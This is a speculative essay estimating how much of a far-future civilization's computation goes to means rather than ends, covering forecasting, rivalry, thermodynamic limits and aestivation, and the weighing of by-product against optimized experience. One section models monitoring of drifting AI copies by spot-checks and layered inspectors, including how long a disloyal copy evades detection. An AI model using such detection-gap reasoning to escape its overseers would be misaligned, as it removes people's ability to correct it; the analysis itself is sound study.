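So worst cases are a poor guide to how much computation a planner would use. Finding the shortest route through 300 cities by the general method would take about 10⁹⁰ steps, but programs that exploit the structure of real maps have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that we are running out of real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that would need a fast method for every NP-hard case. This supports the view that planning takes little computation, at least for problems like today's.

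Most decisions also don't require thinking about the distant future. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* describes a paperclip maximizer's plans as a long chain. It needs matter to make paperclips, probes to find matter, and, many steps later, the next 20 sets of rails for a cart full of titanium. It can lay those rails mostly without considering what the titanium is for. On this account, most of the thinking goes into how to build things like probes and factories. Much of that work ends once they are built, and the finished paperclips do no computation.

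### Why prediction might be expensive

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every τ days, a forecast that starts with error e reaches the largest tolerable error E after

T = τ × log₂(E/e) days.

The forecast horizon therefore grows only with the logarithm of the initial precision. For example, if a weather model's errors double every two days and its starting error is proportional to its grid spacing, halving the spacing extends the forecast by two days. But the model then has eight times as many cells and must take time steps half as long, so it needs 16 times as much computation. Extending the forecast by a month takes 15 halvings, or about 10¹⁸ times as much computation, and extending it by a year takes about 10²²⁰ times as much. Extending forecasts of real weather is even harder, because errors in small eddies grow faster than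 errors in large storms.

This makes long forecasts impossible, but forecasting can still be a small part of the budget. Each two-day extension accounts for fifteen-sixteenths of all the forecasting computation up to that point. If two more days of warning are worth a millionth of the civilization's output, the civilization should stop extending its forecasts when they take about a millionth of its resources. It can often avoid the need for long forecasts by steering. If it checks a habitat's orbit every day and corrects it with a small push, it doesn't need to predict where the habitat would have drifted in a thousand years.

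Rivals are harder to deal with because each has to keep up with the other's thinking. On the Elo scale, a lead of 242 points means odds of about 4 to 1. If ten times the computing brings that lead, a player's odds rise with computing to the power 0.6, which makes chess a Tullock contest with r = 0.6. Two equal rivals playing for a large prize would together spend about 30 percent of its value on thinking, and ten would together spend about 54 percent. Most of this effort would cancel out. The estimate is rough because it comes from chess programs built between 1957 and 2019, and an interstellar conflict may be nothing like chess.

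Rivals who simulate each other may have no natural stopping point. A full simulation of an opponent takes at least as much computation as the opponent's own thinking, and the opponent may be running a simulation too. If the two sides take turns doubling each other's power use, a race that begins with a one-watt computer reaches the Sun's entire output after about 88 doublings. Sometimes a side can avoid this race by acting at random, which takes very little computation. If a habitat under fire dodges left or right at random, the attacker can only guess, however large its computer. But randomness helps only when the aim is to be unpredictable, so it doesn't help a civilization that has to build a better fleet than its rival.

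Research on possible aliens could use any amount of computation, because a civilization could always simulate one more planet or one more kind of mind. The value of perfect information again limits how much simulation is worthwhile. If there is one chance in 1,000 of meeting aliens, and knowing everything about them in advance would save 1 percent of the civilization's resources, the research is worth at most one part in 100,000 of those resources. For a civilization spanning the Milky Way, that is equivalent to 500,000 Suns, far more than the few planets' worth of computing that Tomasik expected an AI to devote to such questions. The limit doesn't apply to a civilization that gives safety absolute priority or wants the knowledge for its own sake.

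### Repairs, backups and disloyal copies

Planning may slow down as a civilization runs out of things to build, but its machines will go on breaking. One precaution is to save a computer's state regularly and go back to the last good copy after a fault. Let each save take C seconds, and let a fault occur every M seconds on average. If the computer saves every t seconds, a fault destroys half an interval's work on average, so the fraction of time lost is about

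C/t + t/(2M).

The computer loses the smallest fraction of its time, √(2C/M), when the interval between saves is t = √(2CM). If each save takes one second (C = 1) and a fault occurs every 1,000 seconds (M = 1,000), it loses about 4.5 percent of its time. With a fault every million seconds, or about every 12 days, it loses 0.14 percent.

Some errors go unnoticed, and catching them may require running the same calculation several times and comparing the results. If a civilization ran everything three times, two-thirds of its operations would be upkeep, which would be worthwhile only if errors would otherwise ruin more than two-thirds of what it produced. Heavy protection makes most sense for a few control systems, because a single wrong bit might do much more harm in a probe's instructions than in a blissful mind. If Bostrom and Shulman are right that running a program twice produces twice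 the experience, then all three runs of a hedonium program would count as hedonium, and only the comparison would be upkeep.

Replacing worn-out hardware mainly takes energy rather than computation. If building a computer takes as much energy as running it for a year, replacement uses about 1 percent of the energy when the computer lasts 100 years, and about one millionth when it lasts a million years. Paperclips in cold, empty space might last even longer without maintenance.

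A civilization also has to make sure that its many copies still share its goals. This is simple for a machine that never learns, because an inspector can compare a short fingerprint of its program with the original's. A mind that learns can drift even if its goals were copied perfectly, so a trusted system has to check its decisions. If that system repeats one decision in 10,000, monitoring adds about 0.01 percent to the computation. A mind that acts against those goals in one decision out of 1,000 would then make about ten million decisions before it was caught. That delay might be acceptable in a mine but not in a weapons system, where one bad decision could be disastrous. Checking every decision before the mind acts on it would at least double the computation.

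The inspectors need inspecting too, which adds little computation if each layer of inspectors is much smaller than the layer it inspects. If every layer uses 1 percent as much computation as the one it inspects, even an endless chain adds only about 1.01 percent to the computation of the original minds. If an inspector has to be as large as the mind it inspects, each new layer adds another 100 percent, and the civilization has to stop at some layer and trust it without inspection.

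Arbital supposes, for the sake of argument, that keeping subordinate agents faithful to the final goal might take 5 percent more computation. This would be worthwhile, because an agent that used less computation but wanted to hoard resources would never give them back. The 5 percent applies only to the computation these agents use, so if they use 1 percent of the total, keeping them faithful takes 0.05 percent of all computation.

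### What today's economy spends

The share of output that goes to investment has been measured for the human economy. The World Bank's *Metadata Glossary* defines investment, or gross capital formation, as net additions to fixed assets, inventories and valuables. In 2020 it made up about 26 percent of world output, according to IndexMundi's *World*, which republishes World Bank data. Factshot's *How much of the economy goes to investment?*, which uses national figures from up to 2024, reports that the median country invests 23.4 percent of its output, the United States 21.8 percent and China 40.6 percent.

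Military spending is much lower. SIPRI (2026), a research institute that tracks arms and conflict, estimates it at $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5 percent of world output. Among the 40 biggest spenders, the share ranged from 0.7 percent in Mexico to 40 percent in Ukraine. Ukraine's share was 3.7 percent in 2016, before Russia's full-scale invasion. A singleton's share might be closer to Mexico's than to Ukraine's, but we can't infer it from a world average.

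The investment figure is no better as a guide. Much investment pays for growth, which ends when a mature civilization runs out of new matter, and some pays for homes that people enjoy living in. The rest of the economy also includes means, such as train tickets to get to work and medicine to treat illness. Both shares measure money, and a warship and a weather forecast of the same price can involve very different amounts of computation. National accounts also don't list planning separately, because the wages of managers, engineers and forecasters are part of the price of almost everything.

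## How temperature and waiting change the count

Shares of energy are closer to shares of computation than shares of money are, but they can still mislead, because a joule pays for more operations in a cold place than in a warm one. The reason is a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

joules of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat, measured in kelvins above absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit that might have been 0 or 1 and is now certainly 0 has become more orderly, so the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much disorder to appear somewhere else. A joule of heat adds more disorder (entropy) to cold surroundings than to warm ones, so cold surroundings need less heat for each bit. The machine doesn't have to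 be in equilibrium for this to hold. According to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021), the limit assumes only an external heat sink at some temperature.

*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) puts the limit at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, roughly room temperature. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, the limit is about 110 times lower. Today's logic gates use some 200,000 times the room-temperature minimum, so the limit doesn't constrain them yet, but a mature civilization might get close to it. The total energy needed depends on the temperature at which the heat finally leaves, so refrigerating the computer wouldn't help, because the refrigerator would use up whatever energy the computer saved.

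Suppose that a civilization spends half its energy on means, with the heat leaving at 300 K, and half on ends, with the heat leaving at temperature T. If every operation erases one bit, the number of operations per joule is proportional to 1/T, and

instrumental share of operations = (1/300)/(1/300 + 1/T) = T/(T + 300).

At 3 K, means account for about 1 percent of operations, although they still take half the energy. Even if they took 99 percent of the energy, they would account for only about half of operations.

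If the planning and defense computers also ran at 3 K, the temperatures would cancel and the share would return to 50 percent. The main reason to run them warmer is size. By Gurses's formula, a sphere that radiates 10²⁶ watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output, is slightly smaller than the Earth's orbit at 300 K. At 3 K its radius is a quarter of a light-year, and a signal takes half a year to cross it. The delay might not matter to blissful minds that don't need to talk to each other, but it would seriously handicap a defense network.

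The computers that serve ends might run warm too. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, finds that a civilization short of building material should generally make its computers small and hot. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, replies that a long-lived civilization is more likely to run short of energy, in which case cold computers are better. At 550 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, equipment settles at about 12 K without refrigeration.

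### Sleeping until the universe cools

The background radiation is cooling as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that advanced civilizations might therefore gather resources, shut down almost everything, and wait. They called this *aestivation*, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and offered it as a reason we see no aliens.

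The hypothesis assumes that nearly every goal benefits from more resources, that information processing is a good measure of how far those resources go, and that the civilization cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Sandberg and his coauthors thought the last assumption likely to hold for a mature civilization, which would face few dangers and could pause its minds so that the wait felt like an instant. The civilization would also need enough internal coordination to stop impatient members from starting early.

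The cooling has a limit because accelerating expansion creates a horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach us. This horizon gives off radiation at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The background should fall to that temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, and each joule could then power about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does now. Converting the Earth's mass to energy would then power more computation than converting the whole observable universe would today.

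Sandberg and colleagues expected the practical gain to be smaller, because computers warm themselves. At the lowest temperature, a civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. They considered 10⁻⁸ K more realistic. Below that, quantum tunneling causes most memory errors, so further cooling hardly reduces them. The background will reach 10⁻⁸ K in about 270 billion years. If matter decays after 10³³ years, a civilization of that size would have to compute faster, and therefore hotter, to use up its fuel in time. The table assumes that half the energy goes to means at 300 K.

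| Temperature at which ends run | Reason for that temperature | Erasures per joule, compared with 3 K | Instrumental share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 K | Today's background | 1 | 1% |
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | Using all the fuel within 10³³ years | 400,000 | 1 in 40 million |
| 10⁻⁸ K | Colder memory is hardly more reliable | 300 million | 1 in 30 billion |
| 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | The horizon's radiation | 10³⁰ | 1 in 10³² |

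(For the second row, the paper gives a total of 10⁸⁰ erasures, but its own power and temperature imply about 10⁹⁰.)

Reaching the lowest temperature could also take much longer than 1.4 trillion years. According to *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, other sources of light will replace the background radiation as the main thing keeping space warm, which could lengthen the wait by many orders of magnitude.

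### Who stays awake

A civilization that slept unguarded might lose its territory to latecomers. Sandberg and his coauthors would leave automatic systems running to keep out invaders, stop young civilizations from launching self-copying probes, and prevent the sleeping civilization's members from starting early. These systems could last extremely long with little equipment. If the civilization slowly adds backup copies, at a logarithmic rate, the systems have some chance of surviving forever, or at least until matter decays.

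The guards could leave the stars burning. Fusion turns only about 0.07 percent of a star's mass into light, which hardly matters to a civilization that can later convert the rest into energy. Someone who shared the paper on a forum, under the heading *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, accepted its physics but thought sleepers would still want to collect dust and round up stars that might escape their galaxies. A commenter added that the losses would be astronomical, even if small compared with a gain of 10³⁰.

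All this activity would account for a very small share of operations. If guarding and gathering used 1 percent of the energy at 300 K, and ends used the rest at 10⁻⁸ K, about one operation in three trillion would be instrumental.

### Computing without erasing

So far, every operation has erased a bit, but computers don't have to work that way. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, any of three input pairs could have produced the result, so the gate has lost information. A *reversible* computer keeps enough information to run each step backward. Landauer knew that an AND gate could be built into a larger reversible one, but *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) recounts that people believed for another decade that computing must erase information. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this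 erasure. The computer stores its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then retraces its steps, which clears the working memory without erasing anything.

A reversible computer still has to clear memory for new answers and correct errors, and correcting an error means erasing something. It also loses energy to a kind of friction, which is smaller when the computer runs slowly. But running slowly allows more time for errors. If friction produces a/t bits of disorder per operation when each operation takes t seconds, and errors produce b bits per second, the total per operation is

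a/t + bt,

which is smallest when t = √(a/b). Let a be 1 and b one millionth. The best speed is then one operation every 1,000 seconds, and each operation produces 0.002 bits of disorder. A defense computer that had to perform one operation per second would produce about one bit each time, or 500 times as much. If the two kinds of computer could each produce the same total disorder, defense would account for only about 0.2 percent of the operations, even with both at the same temperature.

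At the best speed, friction and errors produce equal amounts of disorder. So if a civilization runs hedonium at this speed, half the energy its hedonium uses goes to correcting errors, which is upkeep. But there is only one error per 1,000 operations, so if fixing each one takes ten operations, upkeep is about 1 percent of the hedonium's operations.

### Why waiting may gain nothing

Bennett, Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that the hypothesis tacitly assumes computers can get rid of disorder only by sending it into the background radiation. That may be true in the far future, but today's universe is full of matter that could absorb the disorder instead. Computers use up *negentropy*, the amount of disorder that matter could still absorb before reaching equilibrium. One bit of negentropy is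 enough to erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

Two blocks of metal, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, can illustrate this. Each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. An engine running on the temperature difference can power bit erasure and put the resulting disorder into the colder block. When both blocks reach 250 K, they have absorbed the disorder from erasing about 5 × 10²⁵ bits. No heat has gone into space, so the civilization gets the same result whether it does this today or in a trillion years.

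The blocks are still warm, and the civilization can erase far more bits with their heat if it waits for the sky to cool. If it runs an engine between the blocks and today's 3 K sky, it can erase about 2 × 10²⁸ more bits. If it waits until the sky is at 10⁻⁸ K, it can erase about 5 × 10³⁶. Using the temperature difference between the blocks early reduces that later total by only the 5 × 10²⁵ bits already erased. Bennett and colleagues therefore conclude that a civilization loses nothing by being active now, provided it keeps its waste heat out of the sky. It has a reason to wait only when it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought all of it to the same temperature.

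Even then, the civilization could put off waiting by trapping some of the background radiation in an insulated box. As the sky outside cooled, it would gain new places to put disorder, and it could keep doing this until it ran out of matter for boxes. It could also drop heat into a black hole, which counts as releasing the heat at the black hole's temperature. A black hole with the mass of a billion suns is at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K, far colder than the sky will be for hundreds of billions of years.

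In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson accepts that running computers slowly saves negentropy, but sees this as a reason to start as soon as possible. He also expects a civilization to need substantial activity throughout, to watch for and respond to attacks.

### Whether the small share survives

The reply removes the reason to sleep, but there may still be reason to expect a small instrumental share. In the example of the blocks, suppose that early planning and construction use up the whole temperature difference, and computation for ends uses the remaining heat when the sky is at 10⁻⁸ K. Means then account for about one erasure in 100 billion, even though the civilization has been active all along. Early workers would have to be careful with their waste heat, however, because a planner that radiates it into space at 300 K gives up 30 billion later erasures for each one it performs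 now.

This result depends on whether the late bonus is real. Bennett and his coauthors doubt that their simple model holds at such low temperatures, because it treats the background as an endless heat sink. A civilization might be able to reach only a limited number of the background's photons, and no insulation is perfect. If the bonus doesn't exist, means and ends use the same stock of negentropy. A civilization that uses half its stock on means then performs half its erasures for means, and T/(T + 300) no longer applies. Running ends slowly could still make means a small share of all operations, since more of the operations for ends would be reversible.

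The late bonus also depends on how the universe expands. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculate that accelerating expansion limits the total information an observer can ever process to about 10¹²⁰ bits. If the acceleration grows stronger, the horizon's radiation gets warmer with time, and computing early becomes better than waiting.

All of a paperclip maximizer's computing operations are instrumental at any temperature, though cooling could still save it energy if it kept computers as guards. Sandberg and his coauthors acknowledge that their hypothesis fails if a civilization can turn energy into value without computing.

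Waiting also takes great patience. A 300-million-fold gain over 270 billion years averages about one part in 14 billion per year. A civilization would do better to use its resources now if it discounts the future faster than this, or if its risk of losing everything is greater than one in 14 billion per year. Pausing its minds might remove the impatience, but it wouldn't reduce the risk. An impatient civilization can still compute at 3 K or find a black hole, so its share might be nearer 1 percent than one in 30 billion.

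But guarding resources may have to continue for as long as the ends do. Guards that use 1 percent of the energy, and run as cold and as slowly as the minds they protect, would then perform 1 percent of the operations, however cold the universe gets. Cosmic expansion should eventually make guarding easier. In about 120 billion years, well before the background temperature falls to 10⁻⁸ K, it will have carried typical galaxy clusters out of each other's reach. After that, the guards would mainly have to watch for rebels at home and rivals who arrived before the separation.

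## When by-product experience would outweigh optimized experience

Guards that use 1 percent of a civilization's energy could account for nearly all of its experience or none of it. It depends on whether they feel anything, how strongly, and whether anyone else is producing experience on purpose. A rough comparison needs four numbers:

- m, the fraction of all resources that goes to instrumental computation
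- s, the fraction of that computation that is sentient
- d, the welfare density of the sentient part, as a fraction of the density of optimized experience
- p, the fraction of all resources that goes to deliberately optimized experience

By-product experience outweighs optimized experience when

m × s × d > p.

Both m and p are fractions of everything the civilization controls, including matter it turns into paperclips or never uses. They don't have to add up to 1, so the same formula works for a galaxy full of inert objects. Computation for a final goal unrelated to experience, such as finding the digits of pi, can be added to m.

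All the numbers have to refer to the same resource. If the resource is energy, d compares welfare per joule, so it depends on temperature. Suppose workers that release their heat at 300 K get a tenth as much welfare from each operation as hedonium does. If every operation erases a bit and the hedonium runs at 10⁻⁸ K, it gets 30 billion times as many operations from a joule, so d is about 3 × 10⁻¹² instead of 0.1.

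The table gives the value of p at which the two kinds of experience are equal, for four invented civilizations. The last column shows how much of the Milky Way's stellar mass that would be.

| Civilization | m | s | d | Break-even p | In the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals that must constantly outthink each other | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 4.5 billion Suns |
| Heavy planning by mostly mindless machines | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 5 in a million | 250,000 Suns |
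| Singleton with a few simple workers | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in a billion | 50 Suns |
| Paperclip maximizer that keeps few computers | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 trillion | About five Jupiters |

Since s and d are at most 1, the break-even value is never more than m. A civilization that optimizes more than half its resources therefore always has more optimized experience than by-product experience, whatever its workers feel. Even the rivals in the top row would have slightly more optimized than by-product experience if they turned the remaining tenth of their resources into hedonium (0.1 against 0.09). In the bottom row, if someone had bargained with the paperclip maximizer for a single star and turned it into hedonium, that star would contain about 200 times as much experience as all the maximizer's computers.

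For d to exceed 1, the optimizers must be wrong about welfare. If they filled their star with a program that feels almost nothing, ordinary workers elsewhere could have a higher welfare density than the supposed hedonium.

The formula only compares the two kinds of experience, and the smaller one can still be enormous. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If by-product experience were one ten-trillionth of what those minds experience, it would still equal the experience of a trillion minds per star, more than 100 times the present human population.

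### Weighing one future against another

The paperclip maximizer in the bottom row optimizes nothing, so comparing its by-products with the hedonium of another possible future takes probabilities. Let q₁ be the probability of an indifferent future, in which nobody optimizes experience, and q₂ the probability of a future in which someone does. If both futures have the same resources, and the second has negligible by-products, then by-products make up most of the expected total when

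q₁ × m × s × d > q₂ × p.

Here m, s and d describe the indifferent future, and p describes the other one. The next table shows how many times as likely the indifferent future must be for the two sides to be equal.

| m × s × d in the indifferent future | If optimizers use half of all resources | If optimizers use a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 5.6 times | One-ninetieth as likely is enough |
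| 5 in a million | 100,000 times | 200 times |
| 1 in a billion | 500 million times | 1 million times |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 5 trillion times | 10 billion times |

For someone who gives even a 1 percent chance to a future that turns half of its resources into hedonium, by-products dominate only in the top row. The other rows would require odds against that future far longer than 99 to 1. But if the most we can hope for is a small minority of optimizers, the second row requires odds of only 200 to 1.

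To illustrate how much room there is to improve the future, MacAskill uses figures close to his own views. In this illustration, we have a more than 80 percent chance of surviving this century, but if we survive, the future has less than 10 percent of the value of the best we could feasibly achieve. If optimized happiness were the only thing of value, p would average less than 0.1. An average of 0.1 could mean that p is certain to be 0.1, or that the future has a one in ten chance of being entirely hedonium and otherwise contains none. In the second case, by-products, if they existed, would outweigh hedonium in nine futures out of ten, but they would still need to average more than 0.1 to make up most of the expected total. Few of the combinations in the first table come close to 0.1.

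We may also need to ask who would settle our region of the universe if humans didn't. Tomasik considers a case in which extraterrestrials might. Suppose colonization guided by human values has a value of −0.5, because of the suffering it causes, and colonization by extraterrestrials has a value of −1. If extraterrestrials would come in our absence with probability P, human colonization leads to less expected suffering when P is more than 0.5. But if there is an even chance that humans lose control of colonization, and their successors are as bad as the extraterrestrials, the expected value of colonization from Earth is −0.75, and P has to be more than 0.75.

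Tomasik then lets H be the value of colonization by a rogue AI and assumes that extraterrestrials are as likely as humans to lose control to one. With an even chance of losing control, colonization from Earth is better when

P > (H − 0.5)/(H − 1).

If rogue AIs cause no suffering, H is 0 and P must be more than 0.5. If H is −10, P must be more than about 0.95. A worse H raises the requirement because humans who colonize space will run the risk of creating a rogue AI, while the extraterrestrials may never appear. For an AI that is indifferent to welfare, H consists mainly of by-product suffering, so the comparison depends on m, s and d. Tomasik thought it hard to defend a P above 0.75 when we know so little about why we see no aliens.

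### Why averages mislead

Nobody knows m, s or d to within several orders of magnitude, and using an average for each can mislead. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that m is 0.5, because competition never ends, and a 90 percent chance that it is 10⁻¹⁰. The average is 0.05, but m doesn't have that value in either case.

Let s be 0.01, d be 0.001 and p be one in ten million. If competition is permanent, by-products outweigh optimized experience by 50 to 1. Otherwise, optimized experience outweighs by-products by 100 million to 1. On average, by-products come to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times as much as optimized experience. So by-products make up most of the expected experience, even though optimized experience will probably outweigh them, as it does in nine futures out of ten.

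Averaging the ratio of by-products to optimized experience doesn't help either, because the average is infinite if there is any chance that by-products exist while p is zero.

Another mistake is to average each unknown separately and then multiply the averages. This works only if the unknowns are uncorrelated, since for any two quantities

average of (s × d) = (average of s) × (average of d) + covariance of s and d.

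The values of s and d both depend on which theory of consciousness is true, so multiplying their averages can be misleading. Suppose we are evenly split between a broad theory (s = 1, d = 10⁻¹⁵) and a narrow one (s = 10⁻⁹, d = 1), like those compared earlier. Then s × d is 10⁻¹⁵ on the broad theory and 10⁻⁹ on the narrow one, so its average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The averages of s and d are each about 0.5, and multiplying them gives 0.25, which overstates by-product experience by a factor of 500 million.

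Multiplying the averages can also give too low a figure. Rivalry might both increase planning and require planners sophisticated enough to be conscious. If there is a 10 percent chance that m is 0.5 and s is 0.1, and both are negligible otherwise, multiplying the averages gives 0.0005. The true average of m × s is 0.005, ten times as much.

p is probably linked to the workers' welfare too. People who care enough about experience to optimize it would likely also avoid building workers that suffer. By-product suffering would then be concentrated in futures with no optimized happiness to set against it.

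The shape of the uncertainty matters as much as its size. Suppose our best guess for m × s × d is one in a billion, and we are 80 percent sure that it lies within a factor of 1,000 either way. Analysts often describe such a range with a *log-normal* distribution, a bell curve in orders of magnitude. Its average is

median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, here about 5.4. The average comes to 0.002, two million times the best guess and 2,000 times the top of the range. About 94 percent of it comes from values above 1, which are impossible. If we count all of those as exactly 1, the average falls to about 0.0002. That is still 200 times the top of the range, so even after the correction the result depends almost entirely on possibilities that we consider very unlikely.

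### A published model and its inputs

Hardly anyone has put numbers on these possibilities. Michael Dickens (2016), in *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, did so in a spreadsheet for deciding where to donate. Most inputs are ranges that Dickens was 80 percent sure contained the true value, which the spreadsheet converts to log-normal distributions. In the model, hedonium has a probability of 5 percent and dolorium 1 percent. Hedonium that uses as much energy as a human brain is worth 1,000 units, and an insect's life is worth 0.04 units, after a hundredfold reduction because insects may not be sentient.

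A commenter noticed that these values contradict each other. The commenter estimated that one human brain has about as many neurons as a million typical insects. At 0.04 units each, a million insects are worth 40,000 units, or 40 times as much as the hedonium, which amounts to setting d at 40 in the formula above. But by definition, nothing can be 40 times better than hedonium. Dickens agreed that it was a mistake.

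The commenter also doubted that people would be a fifth as likely to create the worst possible world as the best possible one, and Dickens changed the ratio to one-fiftieth. Another objection about m was that the model gave a 40 percent chance to a universe full of biological life with no significant machine intelligence, although such a civilization would leave almost all of its energy unused. If a tiny fraction of that energy ran machines, the commenter argued, machine minds would outnumber the living things. Dickens accepted this too. The spreadsheet had no scenario with both biological life and a much larger population of machines, so it left out much of the by-product experience that a human-run galaxy might contain.

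Dickens treated good and bad outcomes as uncorrelated, while acknowledging that they share many inputs, such as the number of planets colonized, which would increase both. Suppose a civilization is equally likely to own 1 galaxy or 100, and each galaxy contains 0.6 units of happiness and 0.4 of suffering. The net result is either +0.2 or +20. If happiness and suffering vary independently, there is a one in four chance of combining the happiness of one galaxy with the suffering of 100, for a net result of −39.4. The average is still correct, but the standard deviation is 3.6 times too large, and a future that could only be good now seems to carry a serious risk of disaster.

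The exaggerated spread matters in this model because Dickens gives less weight to uncertain estimates. The spreadsheet combines each estimate with a *prior*, a starting belief about how much good a typical charity does, whose standard deviation is usually half an order of magnitude. If an estimate is uncertain by two orders of magnitude, the combined figure moves only one-seventeenth of the way from the prior to the estimate on a logarithmic scale. An estimate a trillion times as high as the prior therefore puts the combined figure only about five times above the prior. The same commenter objected that such a narrow prior amounts to very strong claims about the world, and that Dickens kept it fixed whatever the evidence. A prior may make sense for charities, since we know something about how others have performed, but we have no record of past galaxies from which to form a prior for m.

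The model's conclusions depended on what counts as good. With Dickens's preferred inputs, campaigning for animals looked about twice as valuable as AI safety research, partly because campaigning might make people more willing to create hedonium. When Dickens assumed that a universe of hedonium would not be good, AI safety looked about twice as valuable as the animal charity The Humane League.

Another commenter pointed out that the model ignored the chance of dying out before the distant future, and suggested correcting for the risk of extinction each time the civilization's age grows tenfold. If that risk is 50 percent, the average chance of still existing over the next 100 billion years is about 7 in 10,000. Over the next million years, it is 32 times as high. So if a civilization does its planning and construction in the first million years and spreads its hedonium evenly over 100 billion,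 the correction makes by-products 32 times as important relative to the hedonium. If the risk is 10 percent, they become only about 1.7 times as important. Dickens expected the risk to fall as a civilization spread to more planets, which would shrink the correction further.

### Happy and unhappy by-products

So far we have compared amounts of experience, whether good or bad. To compare welfare, we have to multiply the amount of by-product experience by b, the balance between pleasant and unpleasant experience.

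If the rivals in the top row of the first table gave 5 percent of their resources to hedonium, their by-products would still produce more experience than the hedonium, 0.09 compared with 0.05. But if 55 percent of the by-product experience were pleasant and the rest unpleasant, b would be only +0.1, and the by-products' net contribution would be 0.009, less than a fifth of the hedonium's. If only 25 percent were pleasant, the by-products would contribute −0.045, and the civilization's total would be barely positive, at +0.005.

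That total turns negative even at the low end of MacAskill's tentative range, where suffering counts four times as much as happiness. The by-products then contribute about −0.25, and the total is about −0.2.

Someone whose only concern is suffering would ignore hedonium and compare unhappy by-products with dolorium. Dolorium could outweigh these by-products even if there were much less of it than hedonium. Under Dickens's revised ratio, a 5 percent chance of hedonium implies a 0.1 percent chance of dolorium. The comparisons here assume that dolorium would fill the whole universe if anyone made it. In the second row of the first table, by-products come to 5 in a million. If 45 percent of them are unpleasant, that is about 2 in a million, and the expected dolorium is more than 400 times as much. In the top row, unhappy by-products come to about 0.04, some 40 times the expected dolorium. So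 the answer for suffering depends on how many workers there are and how they feel, just as much as the answer for happiness does.

On some moral views, no amount of happiness or mild discomfort can matter as much as a single case of extreme agony, so average density is the wrong thing to measure. A d of 0.001 could mean that all workers feel something faint, or that one in a thousand feels pain as intense as dolorium while the others feel nothing. On these views the second case would be a catastrophe and the first only a minor problem, yet the formula gives the same result for both.

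Tomasik gives about a 70 percent probability that colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents, not counting happiness. This probability doesn't include how large the increase or decrease would be. For example, given a 70 percent chance of adding one unit of suffering and a 30 percent chance of preventing three, colonization would probably increase suffering but would reduce it by 0.2 units on average.

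### Whether to use expected values at all

All the comparisons across futures weight each outcome by its probability and add up the results. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues against doing this, even if only consequences matter. It recommends a risk-sensitive decision theory that gives worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. One way to do this is to start from the value of the worst outcome and count only part of the possible improvement on it.

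For example, let a future have a 90 percent chance of being worth +1, thanks to hedonium, and a 10 percent chance of being worth −5, because of suffering workers. Its expected value is +0.4. Suppose that a cautious person squares the probability of doing better than the worst case. The improvement from −5 to +1 is 6 units, so the value is

−5 + 0.9² × 6 = −0.14.

The cautious person would prefer an empty universe, which has a value of zero. The paper argues that such theories sometimes favor human extinction over survival. They give by-product suffering more weight than its average suggests if it occurs in the worst futures.

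The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, raises a more basic difficulty, which is that the future may have no expected value. One of Wilkinson's comparisons is with a puzzle called the Pasadena game. You toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, you win 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and lose that amount when n is even. The chance of needing n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so the outcomes contribute

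1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order the sum approaches about 0.69. But reordering the terms can make them add up to any number, and nothing about the game makes one order correct. The future could resemble this game if ever larger totals of happiness and suffering were possible and their probabilities fell too slowly to offset their size.

Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution of this kind. If so, anyone who ranks options purely by their expected total value must conclude that no real option is better than another. The problem can't arise for a galaxy that has a fixed amount of matter and lasts a limited time, because its total welfare has an upper and a lower limit. It could arise if we give some probability to unlimited resources. Tomasik, for example, raises the possibility that someone discovers how to create more universe. By-products might still make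 up a definite fraction of the experience in each possible future, but there would be no expected total across futures for them to dominate.
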